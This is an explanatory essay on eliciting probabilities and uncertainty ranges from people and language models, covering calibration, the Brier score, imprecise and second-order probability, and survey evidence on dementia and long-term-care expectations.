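# Eliciting imprecise and second-order uncertainty from AI systems about their own beliefs

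## Percent-chance questions and model confidence

Belief elicitation means asking someone how likely an event is and recording the answer. Economists and psychologists do this with people, and AI researchers now do it with language models, because users need to know how far to trust what a model writes. The answer is usually a *point report*, a single number for the probability that an event occurs or that an answer is right.

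The same probability can reflect quite different states of knowledge. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and no further study of the coin would change that answer. For a match between two teams the respondent has never heard of, in a sport without draws, 50 percent is also the natural answer, since nothing favors either side. But a follower of that league might give the first-named team an 85 percent chance of winning, or 20, and five minutes with the league table could move the respondent to either figure. With the coin, only the outcome is uncertain. The match also involves *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which probability applies. A respondent who may answer with a *probability range*, a lower and an upper probability for one event, could say "50" for the coin and "15 to 85" for the match.

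### From words to percentages

Economists were slow to start asking people about their beliefs. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes how they trusted what people do over what they say, and so tried to infer beliefs from choices. This inference often fails, as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Many proposers offer half. Experimenters took this as a preference for fairness, but a selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject anything less will also offer half. Manski works through six types of proposer, pairing two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and four of the six offer an even split. Offers alone do not show whether a proposer is motivated by fairness or by fear of rejection, so researchers also have to ask proposers what they expect.

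Other social scientists did ask people about their expectations, but had them answer in words. The General Social Survey in the United States gave workers four ways to describe their risk of losing their job within a year: "very likely, fairly likely, not too likely, or not at all likely". Manski objects that people attach different meanings to the same phrase, so one worker's "fairly likely" may be another's "not too likely". He also finds the options too coarse. A Census Bureau survey offered women only "yes", "no" and "uncertain" when asking whether they expected to have more children, so a woman who puts the chance at 30 percent and one who puts it at 70 may well both answer "uncertain".

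In 1966, the economist F. Thomas Juster proposed asking consumers how likely they were to buy something instead of whether they intended to. Juster reasoned that a consumer who says "yes, I intend to buy a car" means only that the probability is high enough to make "yes" a better answer than "no", so asking for the probability itself would be more informative. Juster's scale paired phrases with odds, from 99 in 100 for "certain, practically certain" down to 1 in 100 for "no chance, almost no chance", and the answers predicted later purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. Economists nevertheless didn't take up the idea for about 25 years.

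Surveys began asking percent-chance questions in the early 1990s. They included the Health and Retirement Study in the United States, the Bank of Italy's household survey, and the Survey of Economic Expectations, which Manski designed with Jeff Dominitz. Interviewers for the Survey of Economic Expectations first explained the scale from 0 to 100 and practiced with a question about the chance of rain tomorrow. Then they asked workers for the "percent chance that you will lose your job during the next 12 months". The answers can be used to calculate other probabilities. A worker who gives a 20 percent chance of losing their job, and a 60 percent chance of then finding an equally good one, has implied an 8 percent chance (20 percent of 40 percent) of losing the job and not finding one as good.

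Respondents answered percent-chance questions as readily as verbal ones and used the whole scale, mostly in steps of five, although skeptics had predicted that people would refuse or say only 0, 50 or 100. Among 3,561 workers interviewed between 1994 and early 1998, the median answer on job loss was 5 percent and the mean was 14.7 percent. But some psychologists suspected that people who answer "50" may mean something closer to "who knows", and Manski suggested letting respondents answer with a range.

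### Three numbers from a language model

Language models can also answer percent-chance questions. A probability that a model states in its text when asked is called *verbalized confidence*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told each model to reason briefly, choose an answer, and give a number from 0 to 1 that honestly reflected the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a number for every option, and the researchers rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1.

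A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it computes *token probabilities*, one for every token that could come next. A researcher with access to them can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose A has 0.45, the other three letters have 0.15 each, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over irrelevant tokens. Dividing A's 0.45 by the letters' total of 0.90 gives A a probability of 50 percent.

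That figure is the probability that the model writes "A", which may differ from the probability that A is true. Once a model has reasoned that "the answer should be C", it will almost certainly write C, even if the reasoning was weak. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem. They could compare token probabilities with stated confidence for three models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and in most cases they matched the models' actual success slightly less well.

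The third number is the *answer frequency*. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a researcher can ask a model the same question 100 times and count the answers. Suppose a model must name the winner of a match between two unknown teams. It names the home side in 95 of 100 runs, because home sides win somewhat more often, and each time it states a 55 percent chance of being right. The 95 percent measures how consistently the model gives that answer, while the 55 percent is its estimate that the answer is right. The frequency also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the leading answer comes up practically every time, however small its lead. Michael and colleagues ran ten of their eleven models at temperature 0, so their results concern what models state, not how much their answers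 vary.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which the events occur. If a model is well calibrated, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers at 60 percent and gets 80 right. Both gaps are 20 points, so the expected calibration error is 20 points. But average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75 percent, so a measure of overconfidence that subtracts accuracy from confidence is zero, and both measures are needed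 to describe the model's behavior.

Calibration does not show whether a forecaster's answer of 50 percent reflects known odds, ignorance, or withheld knowledge. A forecaster who says 50 percent for every fair coin is well calibrated. So is one who says 50 percent for the first-named team in every match, if the order of the names is random. An expert on the league who knows which teams are favored but still says 50 percent every time is also well calibrated.

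Eliciting what the expert knows requires a *proper scoring rule*, under which an agent with a precise belief expects to do best by reporting it. The Brier score is the simplest. It counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the penalty is the squared difference between that value and the report. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60 percent chance and reports 0.6. The penalty is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not, so the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The table compares this with the expected penalties for other reports, and with those under a rule that uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference.

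| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain-difference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For a forecaster whose probability is 0.6, the expected Brier penalty for a report *r* is 0.24 + (*r* − 0.6)². Any departure from 0.6 raises the penalty, though small departures raise it very little. If the penalty is instead the plain difference between the report and the outcome, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty, so that rule is improper, even though it looks just as reasonable at first.

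The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares only about the expected score, with no aversion to risk, and somebody finds out what happened. Manski cites the second condition as an important reason survey researchers had not paid respondents by such rules, because checking who lost a job or bought a car is often impractical. Tests of language models mostly avoid this problem because the researcher already has the answers. The forecaster must also have a precise belief. Someone whose honest view of the match is "15 to 85" has no single number for the Brier score to elicit, and scoring ranges is difficult in other ways.

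### How well point reports do

Michael and colleagues preregistered their main analyses. The eleven models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the frontier. Across the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while 79 percent of their answers were correct.

That average depends heavily on the mix of questions. On logic puzzles from the law-school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86 percent confidence and got 36 percent right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it stated 79 percent confidence and got 93 percent right. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

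But logic puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives the model an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the actual probability. On average, models stated a 34.2 percent chance for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6 percent, and an 80.5 percent chance for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0 percent.

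Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better on this test than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points against 15.0. The average confidence stated by Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, was 80 percent against a true 53, and it barely fell as the questions got harder. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had another model judge the responses, and it found clear use of specific life-table values in 71 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses showed almost no sign of this, and its error was still only 4.0 points, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

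LifeEval resembles the coin example because life tables fix the probability, so a perfect reply is a single number. The study included no case like the match. In 54 cases, models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and the researchers dropped these replies because they had not planned how to score them.

The models of late 2026 have been measured on a cruder sign of confidence, whether they answer a question or admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions. It argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalize declining to answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore adds *p*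 − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50 percent.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate varies widely among leading models. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

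The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, and 11 percent of the remaining 42 comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent and a net score (right minus wrong) of 48, which together imply roughly 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. It gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

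OpenAI's models had improved sharply before this. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Those figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because the firm revised its question set in October, dropping questions that had become too easy or were public (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate also doesn't measure calibration, since a model that guesses at everything could still accurately give its worst guesses a 20 percent chance of being right if someone asked.

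Even a perfectly calibrated model could write "50 percent" for both the coin and the match. Letting it report ranges or sets of probabilities would allow it to distinguish them, but would also open new ways to misreport. For example, a model that answers "0 to 100 percent" to everything can never be wrong, but it gives the user no information. Anyone who wants these richer reports therefore has to settle whether they are more honest than a single probability, meaning that their width reflects what the model's evidence leaves open, and whether people who act on them make better decisions than they would with a single number.

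## What a range can mean: imprecision, second-order probability and rounding

Suppose an interviewer asks how likely the home team is to win tomorrow's match, in a sport without draws, and the respondent answers "30 to 50 percent". That range could mean at least five things, and the interviewer has to know which one the respondent intends to judge whether the answer is honest.

A respondent who gives a range of 30% to 50% may hold an *imprecise probability*, a belief that must be represented by a range or a set of distributions instead of one number. In that case, the respondent's evidence rules out anything below 30% or above 50% but gives no reason to favor any particular figure in between.

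The respondent may instead have in mind a *second-order probability*, which is a probability distribution over the event's probability. They might think 40 percent is the most likely value, with 30 and 50 percent much less likely, and report the range that contains 90 percent of the distribution. The interviewer hears only the two endpoints, and can't tell where the peak is or whether the range contains 90 percent of the distribution or 60.

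A respondent with a precise belief, say 42 percent, may also answer with a range because a finer answer seems pretentious or not worth the effort. This is a form of *rounding*, which means reporting a belief more coarsely than one holds it. Surveys can distinguish rounding from real imprecision by asking again. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) let people who had rounded their first answer replace it with an exact number or a range.

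A respondent who gives a range may only be reporting a disagreement between sources. For example, one newspaper puts the home team's chances at 30 percent and another at 50, and the respondent has no view of their own.

Finally, the respondent may be answering a different question. A *quantity range* is a lower and an upper value for an unknown number, meant to contain it with a stated probability. Someone who expects the team to win between 30 and 50 percent of its games this season has given a quantity range for a share of games, not a range for the probability of winning tomorrow. A team with a chance of exactly 40 percent in each of 40 independent games has about an 85 percent chance of winning between 12 and 20 of them, so someone can give a wide range for the season while holding a precise belief about every game.

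Follow-up questions can often tell these cases apart.

| What the answer reports | Follow-up question | A reply that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise probability | Does any number in the range stand out? | "No" |
| Second-order probability | How likely is it that the probability is above 45 percent? | "About one in five" |
| Rounded precise belief | Can you give an exact number? | "42" |
| Disagreement among sources | Where does the 30 come from? | The name of a newspaper |
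| Misapplied quantity range | What is the range for? | "The share of games they'll win" |

The cases can overlap. A respondent who trusts both newspapers equally may form an imprecise belief because the newspapers disagree. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) argues that precise and imprecise probabilities describe two different aspects of the same vague belief, so one person could sincerely offer both a range and a best guess inside it.

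Sometimes a probability is an unknown quantity, and then a quantity range for it makes sense. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) concerns the probability that a language model does not fail in a given domain of use. A long series of tests would reveal that probability, at least approximately. But the teams play tomorrow's match only once, so nobody can check afterwards whether the probability was between 30 and 50 percent.

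### Lower and upper probabilities

The usual formal account of imprecise belief starts from a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions, none of which the agent's evidence singles out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of it as a committee whose members each have a complete set of precise opinions. The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the highest. (Strictly these are an infimum and a supremum, since a set can come arbitrarily close to a bound without reaching it.) For a credal set *C* and an event *A*:

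lower *P*(*A*) = inf { *p*(*A*) : *p* in *C* }

upper *P*(*A*) = sup { *p*(*A*) : *p* in *C* }

The probability range runs from the lower to the upper probability. Upper *P*(*A*) equals 1 − lower *P*(not *A*), so a respondent who says "30 to 50" for a home win is committed to "50 to 70" for a home loss. If all members of the set agree about an event, the range shrinks to a point. When new evidence arrives, each member updates on it in the ordinary way, and the updated members make up the new set.

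The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to make "imprecise probability" the standard term, interpreted these numbers as betting prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains that the lower probability gives the most an agent would pay for a bet, and the upper probability gives the least the agent would sell it for. For a ticket that pays $100 if the home team wins, those prices are $30 and $50. At prices in between, the agent neither buys nor sells. Bruno de Finetti's older theory assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it, which makes the two prices equal. Walley's theory drops that assumption but still requires the agent's prices to be consistent. An agent who would pay $60 for a ticket on a win and $60 for a ticket on a loss is inconsistent, because the agent would spend $120 to collect $100. A theorem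 connects the prices to the committee by showing that buying prices are consistent in Walley's sense exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of probability distributions.

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes two ways to interpret a set of probabilities. On the "black box" reading, the agent has a single probability that observers, and perhaps the agent, cannot determine exactly. Each member of the set is a hypothesis about that probability. On the "permissibility" reading, which Levi favors, the agent has no such hidden probability and may use any member of the set to calculate expected values.

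Suppose the ticket on the home team costs $40. On the black-box reading, buying it is right if the hidden probability is 43 percent and wrong if it is 37 percent, and the agent does not know which it is. On the permissibility reading, expected value does not determine whether to buy, because some permitted probabilities favor buying and others refusing. Levi calls only the black-box case "imprecise" and the other "indeterminate", but most later writers use "imprecise" for both.

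The difference matters for honesty. If there is a hidden 42, then "42" is the most informative truthful answer, and "30 to 50" resembles the margin of error on a measurement. If there is no hidden number, every point report is more precise than the belief behind it, and better introspection would not help. Levi insists that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have no single probability, because any particular number would be arbitrary when the evidence is thin.

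### What a range leaves out

For a single yes-or-no event, a range conveys nearly everything in a credal set. With three or more outcomes it can lose a lot. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football match that can end in a win, a draw or a loss. A subject makes three judgments: the team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three form a triangle, with these corners:

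| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second corner | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third corner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Reading down the columns gives ranges of 33 to 50 percent for a win, 25 to 50 for a draw, and 0 to 33 for a loss. These ranges allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which make a draw more likely than a win and so contradict the subject's second judgment. A bet that wins $1 if the team wins and loses $1 if it draws has an expected value of at least zero by the subject's own judgments, but it could be as low as −1/6 of a dollar by the ranges alone. The ranges also lose information about what the subject would think after learning more. If the subject hears that the team did not lose, the chance of a win is at least 50 percent according to the original judgments, but only at least 40 percent according to the ranges.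 Walley has found lower and upper probabilities inadequate in many applications for reasons like these.

Even for a yes-or-no event, a range can include probabilities that aren't in the respondent's credal set. Suppose a friend says that one of two tennis players is far better than the other but can't remember which. The respondent's credal set for the first player winning might contain just two probabilities, 10 and 90 percent. The *convex hull* of a set consists of its members and all their weighted averages, so here it is the whole range from 10 to 90 percent. That range includes 50 percent, which would mean that the players are evenly matched, contrary to what the friend said.

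Levi requires credal sets to be convex because he holds that each weighted average of the members is a possible way of resolving the conflict between them. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, treat a set and its convex hull as the same belief because both give the same lowest and highest expected scores, under every scoring rule and for every report. They prove that this holds for any two sets exactly when their hulls are the same. Their definition of an imprecise forecast also covers several of the cases above: a belief that is truly imprecise, a belief drawn from conflicting sources, and a joint report by several forecasters who each have a precise view.

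However, averaging can lose something the sources agree on, such as the independence of two events. Suppose one forecaster gives the home team a 1/3 chance in each of two matches, another gives it a 2/3 chance in each, and both regard the matches as independent. They then put the chance of two home wins at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively. Averaging the forecasters with equal weight gives each home team a 1/2 chance and two home wins a 5/18 chance, about 28 percent, whereas independence would require 25 percent. Under the average, a home win in one match makes a home win in the other more likely, which both forecasters deny. This does not matter for a question about one match, but anyone combining the answers to several questions would have to keep the original forecasts.

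Some researchers use a simpler tool, the *possibility function*. It gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how possible it is, and at least one outcome must get a 1. An event is as possible as its most possible outcome. Walley classes these functions as a special kind of upper probability and as the least general of the models in the 1999 paper. Since some outcome has possibility 1, either an event or its opposite must have an upper probability of 100 percent. Any range for a yes-or-no event must therefore begin at 0 or end at 100 percent, so a possibility function can yield "0 to 50 percent" but not "30 to 50 percent".

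### Second-order probability and resilience

Unlike a range, a second-order probability distribution can make some values more likely than others. The standard example is a coin whose long-run share of heads, *p*, is uncertain. A Beta distribution can describe beliefs about *p*. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1) and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(1,1) gives all values of *p* equal density, which suits a coin nobody has tossed. Beta(50,50) has about 95 percent of its probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which suits a coin that has landed heads about half the time over many tosses.

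Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, so they give the same 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss, but new evidence shifts them by different amounts. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) gives the general rule for updating after *y* heads in *n* tosses, which is to multiply the density by *p*^*y* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*y*) and rescale it so that it integrates to 1. A single head multiplies the density by *p*, which turns Beta(*a*, *b*) into Beta(*a* + 1, *b*). The flat distribution becomes Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3, or 0.667. The concentrated one becomes Beta(51,50), with a mean of 51/101, or 0.505. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence *resilience*.

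The table adds a trick coin, which lands heads either 10 or 90 percent of the time, with each equally likely.

| Belief about the coin | Chance of heads | Chance of heads after one head | Chance of two heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record, Beta(50,50) | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.252 |
| Never tossed, Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Trick coin, 10 or 90 percent | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.410 |

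The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes a similar comparison by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who used three tennis matches. In the first, the respondent knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, the respondent has never heard of them. In the third, the respondent knows that one player is much better, but not which one. Gärdenfors and Sahlin rated how reliable each possible probability was, instead of assigning it a second-order probability. The shapes are much the same, with a sharp peak at 50 percent for the first match, a broad spread for the second, and a U with its high points at the two ends for the third. Ranges would separate the first match from the other two, but would barely distinguish the second from the third.

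For a single bet, all this detail drops out. If μ(*p*) is the second-order probability that the chance of heads is *p*, the overall chance of heads is the average

*p*\* = Σ μ(*p*) × *p*,

with an integral in place of the sum for a continuous distribution. A ticket that pays $100 for heads on the next toss is worth $50 for every coin in the table. Savage credits this objection to Max Woodbury. People introduce second-order probabilities because they doubt that one number can represent an unsure opinion, but the second-order probabilities themselves imply one number, and that number then determines the bet.

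The collapse is less damaging when a bet depends on more than one toss. A ticket that pays $100 for two heads in a row is worth about $25 for the coin with a long record, $33 for the untossed coin and $41 for the trick coin. Second-order probabilities also matter to someone who can watch a few tosses before betting. Savage could accept this without accepting a second layer of belief. On the analysis he takes from de Finetti, if a person thinks the order of the tosses makes no difference, their ordinary probabilities for sequences of tosses already determine the distribution of *p*. That distribution describes what the person expects the proportion of heads to be in a great many future tosses.

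A match that will be played only once is not part of such a sequence, so a second-order distribution for it needs another meaning. It can be read as a forecast of the respondent's own opinion after learning more. Suppose a respondent says "50" for two unknown teams and expects the league table to change that to either 85 or 20. The respondent must then give 85 a probability of about 46 percent, because the average of the prospective opinions, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the present one.

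A credal set does not reduce to a single probability in this way, because its members carry no weights. If the set runs from 30 to 50 percent, the $100 ticket is worth anything from $30 to $50. Choosing the midpoint, $40, would add a judgment that the respondent never made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that an agent who acts on the average of a second-order distribution has in effect a precise belief, and that one who uses the distribution in some other way departs from orthodox decision theory as much as someone with a credal set.

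Savage's other objection is that second-order probabilities lead to an endless hierarchy. Someone unsure about the chance of heads has no obvious reason to be sure of Beta(1,1). Beta(2,2) is also symmetrical, has the same mean, and is only mildly more concentrated around it, but after one head it gives a probability of 0.6 for another, compared with 0.667 under Beta(1,1). Choosing between them might then require third-order probabilities. Savage thought such a hierarchy would be hard to interpret and would make the theory less realistic. A footnote in the book describes another way to represent unsure opinions, a convex set of probability measures, as "tempting".

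### The evidential argument for imprecise belief

Levi and the philosopher James Joyce, among others, argue that credal sets are sometimes the correct response to the evidence, and more than a concession to human limits. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sparse or unspecific evidence often does not single out one probability.
2. A belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.
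3. So when evidence is sparse or unspecific, a belief often should not consist of a single probability.

An example by the philosopher Adam Elga, quoted in the encyclopedia, illustrates the first premise. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to see why 40 percent would be a better answer than 35.

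A defender of precise probabilities can reply that ignorance does single out a probability, because someone with no reason to favor any possibility should treat them all alike. For a coin, this gives 50 percent. In other cases, the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a driver takes between one and two hours to cover 60 kilometers, and nothing else is known. Treating all durations alike gives a 1/3 chance that the average speed was above 45 kilometers per hour, since a trip at such a speed takes less than 80 minutes. Treating all speeds between 30 and 60 kilometers per hour alike gives 1/2. The evidence does not favor either description, and a credal set can include both answers.

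The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield challenges the first premise more directly. She holds that evidence always supports a precise probability, though people with limited powers of calculation are not obliged to find it. According to the encyclopedia, her view may explain some cases of imprecision, where the evidence is too complex to process, but it does not show that sparse evidence also supports a precise probability.

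The second premise draws on a stronger claim by the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, that sharp evidence warrants sharp belief and fuzzy evidence warrants at best fuzzy belief. The argument requires only that evidence sometimes makes a precise belief inappropriate. Some philosophers reject even that. On a view that goes back to William James, people may believe whatever is consistent with their evidence, so a person who settles on 40 percent for the toothpaste has done nothing wrong. Mark Kaplan answers that this is false precision. Being made to pick a number does not give a person who says 0.8 a reason for choosing it.

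The main disagreement seems to be about the second premise. If a belief is simply whatever guides a person's bets, choosing a number arbitrarily is harmless. It also avoids some awkward sequences of choices for which Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* criticizes imprecise believers. But an arbitrary number misleads anyone who relies on it if a belief is also supposed to convey what the evidence supports. Users who ask a language model for a probability generally want to know what the evidence supports, so the second premise is plausible for that purpose.

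The conclusion covers only what people with sparse evidence should avoid. Joyce goes further and proposes that the credal set should contain every probability function the evidence does not exclude. The width of a range is an unsafe guide to the amount of evidence behind it. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A range can also widen when new evidence arrives, an effect called dilation.

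### The precise Bayesian reply and the choice of a set

The evidential argument is appealing largely because of cases like the two coins, where a single number seems to leave out a difference in evidence. Precise Bayesians reply that their theory already represents this difference, because a person's belief state includes conditional probabilities, such as the chance of heads given that the last toss was heads. This probability is 0.505 for the coin with the long record and 0.667 for the untossed coin, so a single probability function can represent both the balance of the evidence and its weight.

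The encyclopedia accepts the point but notes that resilience cannot justify many people's preference for betting on the coin with the long record, because both tickets are worth $50 to a precise Bayesian. Whether the preference needs a justification is a separate question, since it may be an *ambiguity attitude*, a like or dislike of acting under ambiguity, rather than a belief.

The reply is strong as a claim about belief but much weaker as a defense of point reports, because someone who hears only "50 percent" learns none of the conditional probabilities that carry the extra information. A precise Bayesian therefore also has reason to ask for more than one number, such as a second-order distribution or the answer to "what would you say after seeing one more head?" A respondent with a truly imprecise belief cannot answer such questions with single numbers either.

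A range can also be too precise. If the evidence does not justify a probability of exactly 42 percent, it may not justify a lower bound of exactly 30 rather than 29 or 31. One could move to sets of credal sets, but the same problem would recur at each level. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this the "uncertainty escalator" and would stop at a single probability. The encyclopedia's answer is that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its use requires, just as a calculation of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. This is a reasonable defense of ranges as a tool, but it means accepting that the endpoints are approximate.

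An agent that starts with no evidence faces a more serious difficulty. If its credal set must contain every probability that the evidence does not exclude, its range for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 100 percent, and ordinary updating never narrows it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Suppose the agent makes an observation that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A member of the set that began at 1 percent rises to about 9 percent, but one that began at one in a million rises only to about one in 100,000, and others began lower still. However much evidence comes in, some members remain close to 0 percent and others close to 100.

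The solution is to exclude the distributions that evidence moves least. For a coin, the set might contain every Beta(*a*, *b*) in which *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 2. The chance of heads then starts out anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. After one head it is (*a* + 1)/3, which gives a range of 33 to 100 percent. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the range is 49 to 51 percent. Each of these second-order distributions reduces to its mean for a single bet, but the set still gives a range. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* also uses a set of second-order distributions, updating a family of distributions for a model's chance of not failing and taking the lower and upper limits of the results.

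But the evidence doesn't require *a* and *b* to add up to 2. If they add up to 20, the same 100 tosses leave a range of 42 to 58 percent. Two honest agents who watched the same tosses can report ranges of 2 points and 16 points because they started with different sets. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this kind of problem as a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. The imprecise believer's range stays wide despite new evidence, and the ways of avoiding this seem to rely on something other than evidence.

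## What household surveys found when they allowed ranges

The case for imprecise belief relies heavily on invented examples, such as the stranger with a jellyfish in a bag. Surveys can show whether people hold imprecise beliefs about their own lives and can measure those beliefs. The fullest evidence comes from a short set of questions, called a module, that Giustinelli and colleagues added in 2016 to the Health and Retirement Study, a large national survey of Americans aged 50 and over.

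### Asking about dementia, then asking again

The researchers chose dementia because they expected people to be unsure about it. Online tools could estimate a person's risk of heart disease or breast cancer, but they knew of no such tool for dementia. A random subsample of 1,293 people took the module, none of whom lived in a nursing home or had a dementia diagnosis. The researchers dropped 38 people whose answers were illogical, leaving 1,255.

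Interviewers explained what dementia is and asked each person for the "percent chance that you will develop dementia sometime in the future". In the survey's ordinary questions, interviewers who hear a range must ask for a single number instead. In the module, they recorded the person's first answer, even if it was a range, and the follow-up depended on that answer.

| First answer | Follow-up | Group |
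|---|---|---|
| A number | Was that exact, or were you rounding or approximating? | Exact, if the person said so |
| A number the person had rounded | Please try without rounding. You may give a range if you are uncertain. | Rounded after a new number; imprecise after a range or "don't know" |
| A range | What single number would you give if you had to? | Imprecise |
| "Don't know" | Are you uncertain about the chances, or is it something else? If uncertain, what range would you give? | Imprecise, if uncertain about the chances |

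The imprecise group included 46.5 percent of respondents. Another 34.8 percent said their first number was exact, and 14.3 percent had rounded but gave a precise number on the second try. The other 4.4 percent gave too few usable answers to fit any group.

Only 6.5 percent of the sample gave a range unprompted, but most of those who said they had rounded their answer gave one when the interviewer invited it. The median range was 20 percentage points wide. At least a tenth of the ranges spanned 80 points or more, though only about 2 percent were *vacuous reports*, meaning ranges from 0 to 100 percent.

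Confusion does not seem to explain these ranges. More educated people were less likely to round and more likely to be in the imprecise group. Within that group, people who scored higher on the survey's cognition measure gave ranges that were nearly 7 points wider on average.

Calling a number exact is weak evidence of knowledge. About 35 percent of the respondents who called their answer exact put their chance of dementia at 0. The medical studies the researchers cite estimate the lifetime risk at 14 to 37 percent, depending on age, sex and birth cohort. Some of these respondents may have had good reasons to expect a below-average risk, but hardly anyone has evidence that would justify exactly zero.

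### Long-term care, with dementia settled

Before the dementia question, interviewers randomly assigned people to give their chance of buying long-term care insurance (578 people) or of entering a nursing home (677 people). After the dementia question, interviewers asked about care again, asking each person to suppose first that they would never develop dementia, and then that they would. The same probes followed each answer.

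| Share of answers in the imprecise group | Buying insurance | Entering a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| No supposition | 42% | 46% |
| Supposing no dementia | 25% | 27% |
| Supposing dementia | 17% | 25% |

Exact answers became more common, rising from 38 percent to 61 and 67 percent for insurance, and from 34 percent to 55 and 59 percent for nursing homes. This is the expected result if people give ranges because they lack information and then receive some of what was missing. Similarly, a respondent who answered "15 to 85" for the unknown match could narrow that range considerably after seeing the league table.

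The order of the questions might also explain this. Respondents had been through the probes twice before they reached the suppositions, and could have noticed that saying "exact" brought on the next question sooner. But if they were growing impatient, imprecision should also have fallen between the opening question about care and the one about dementia, and it did not.

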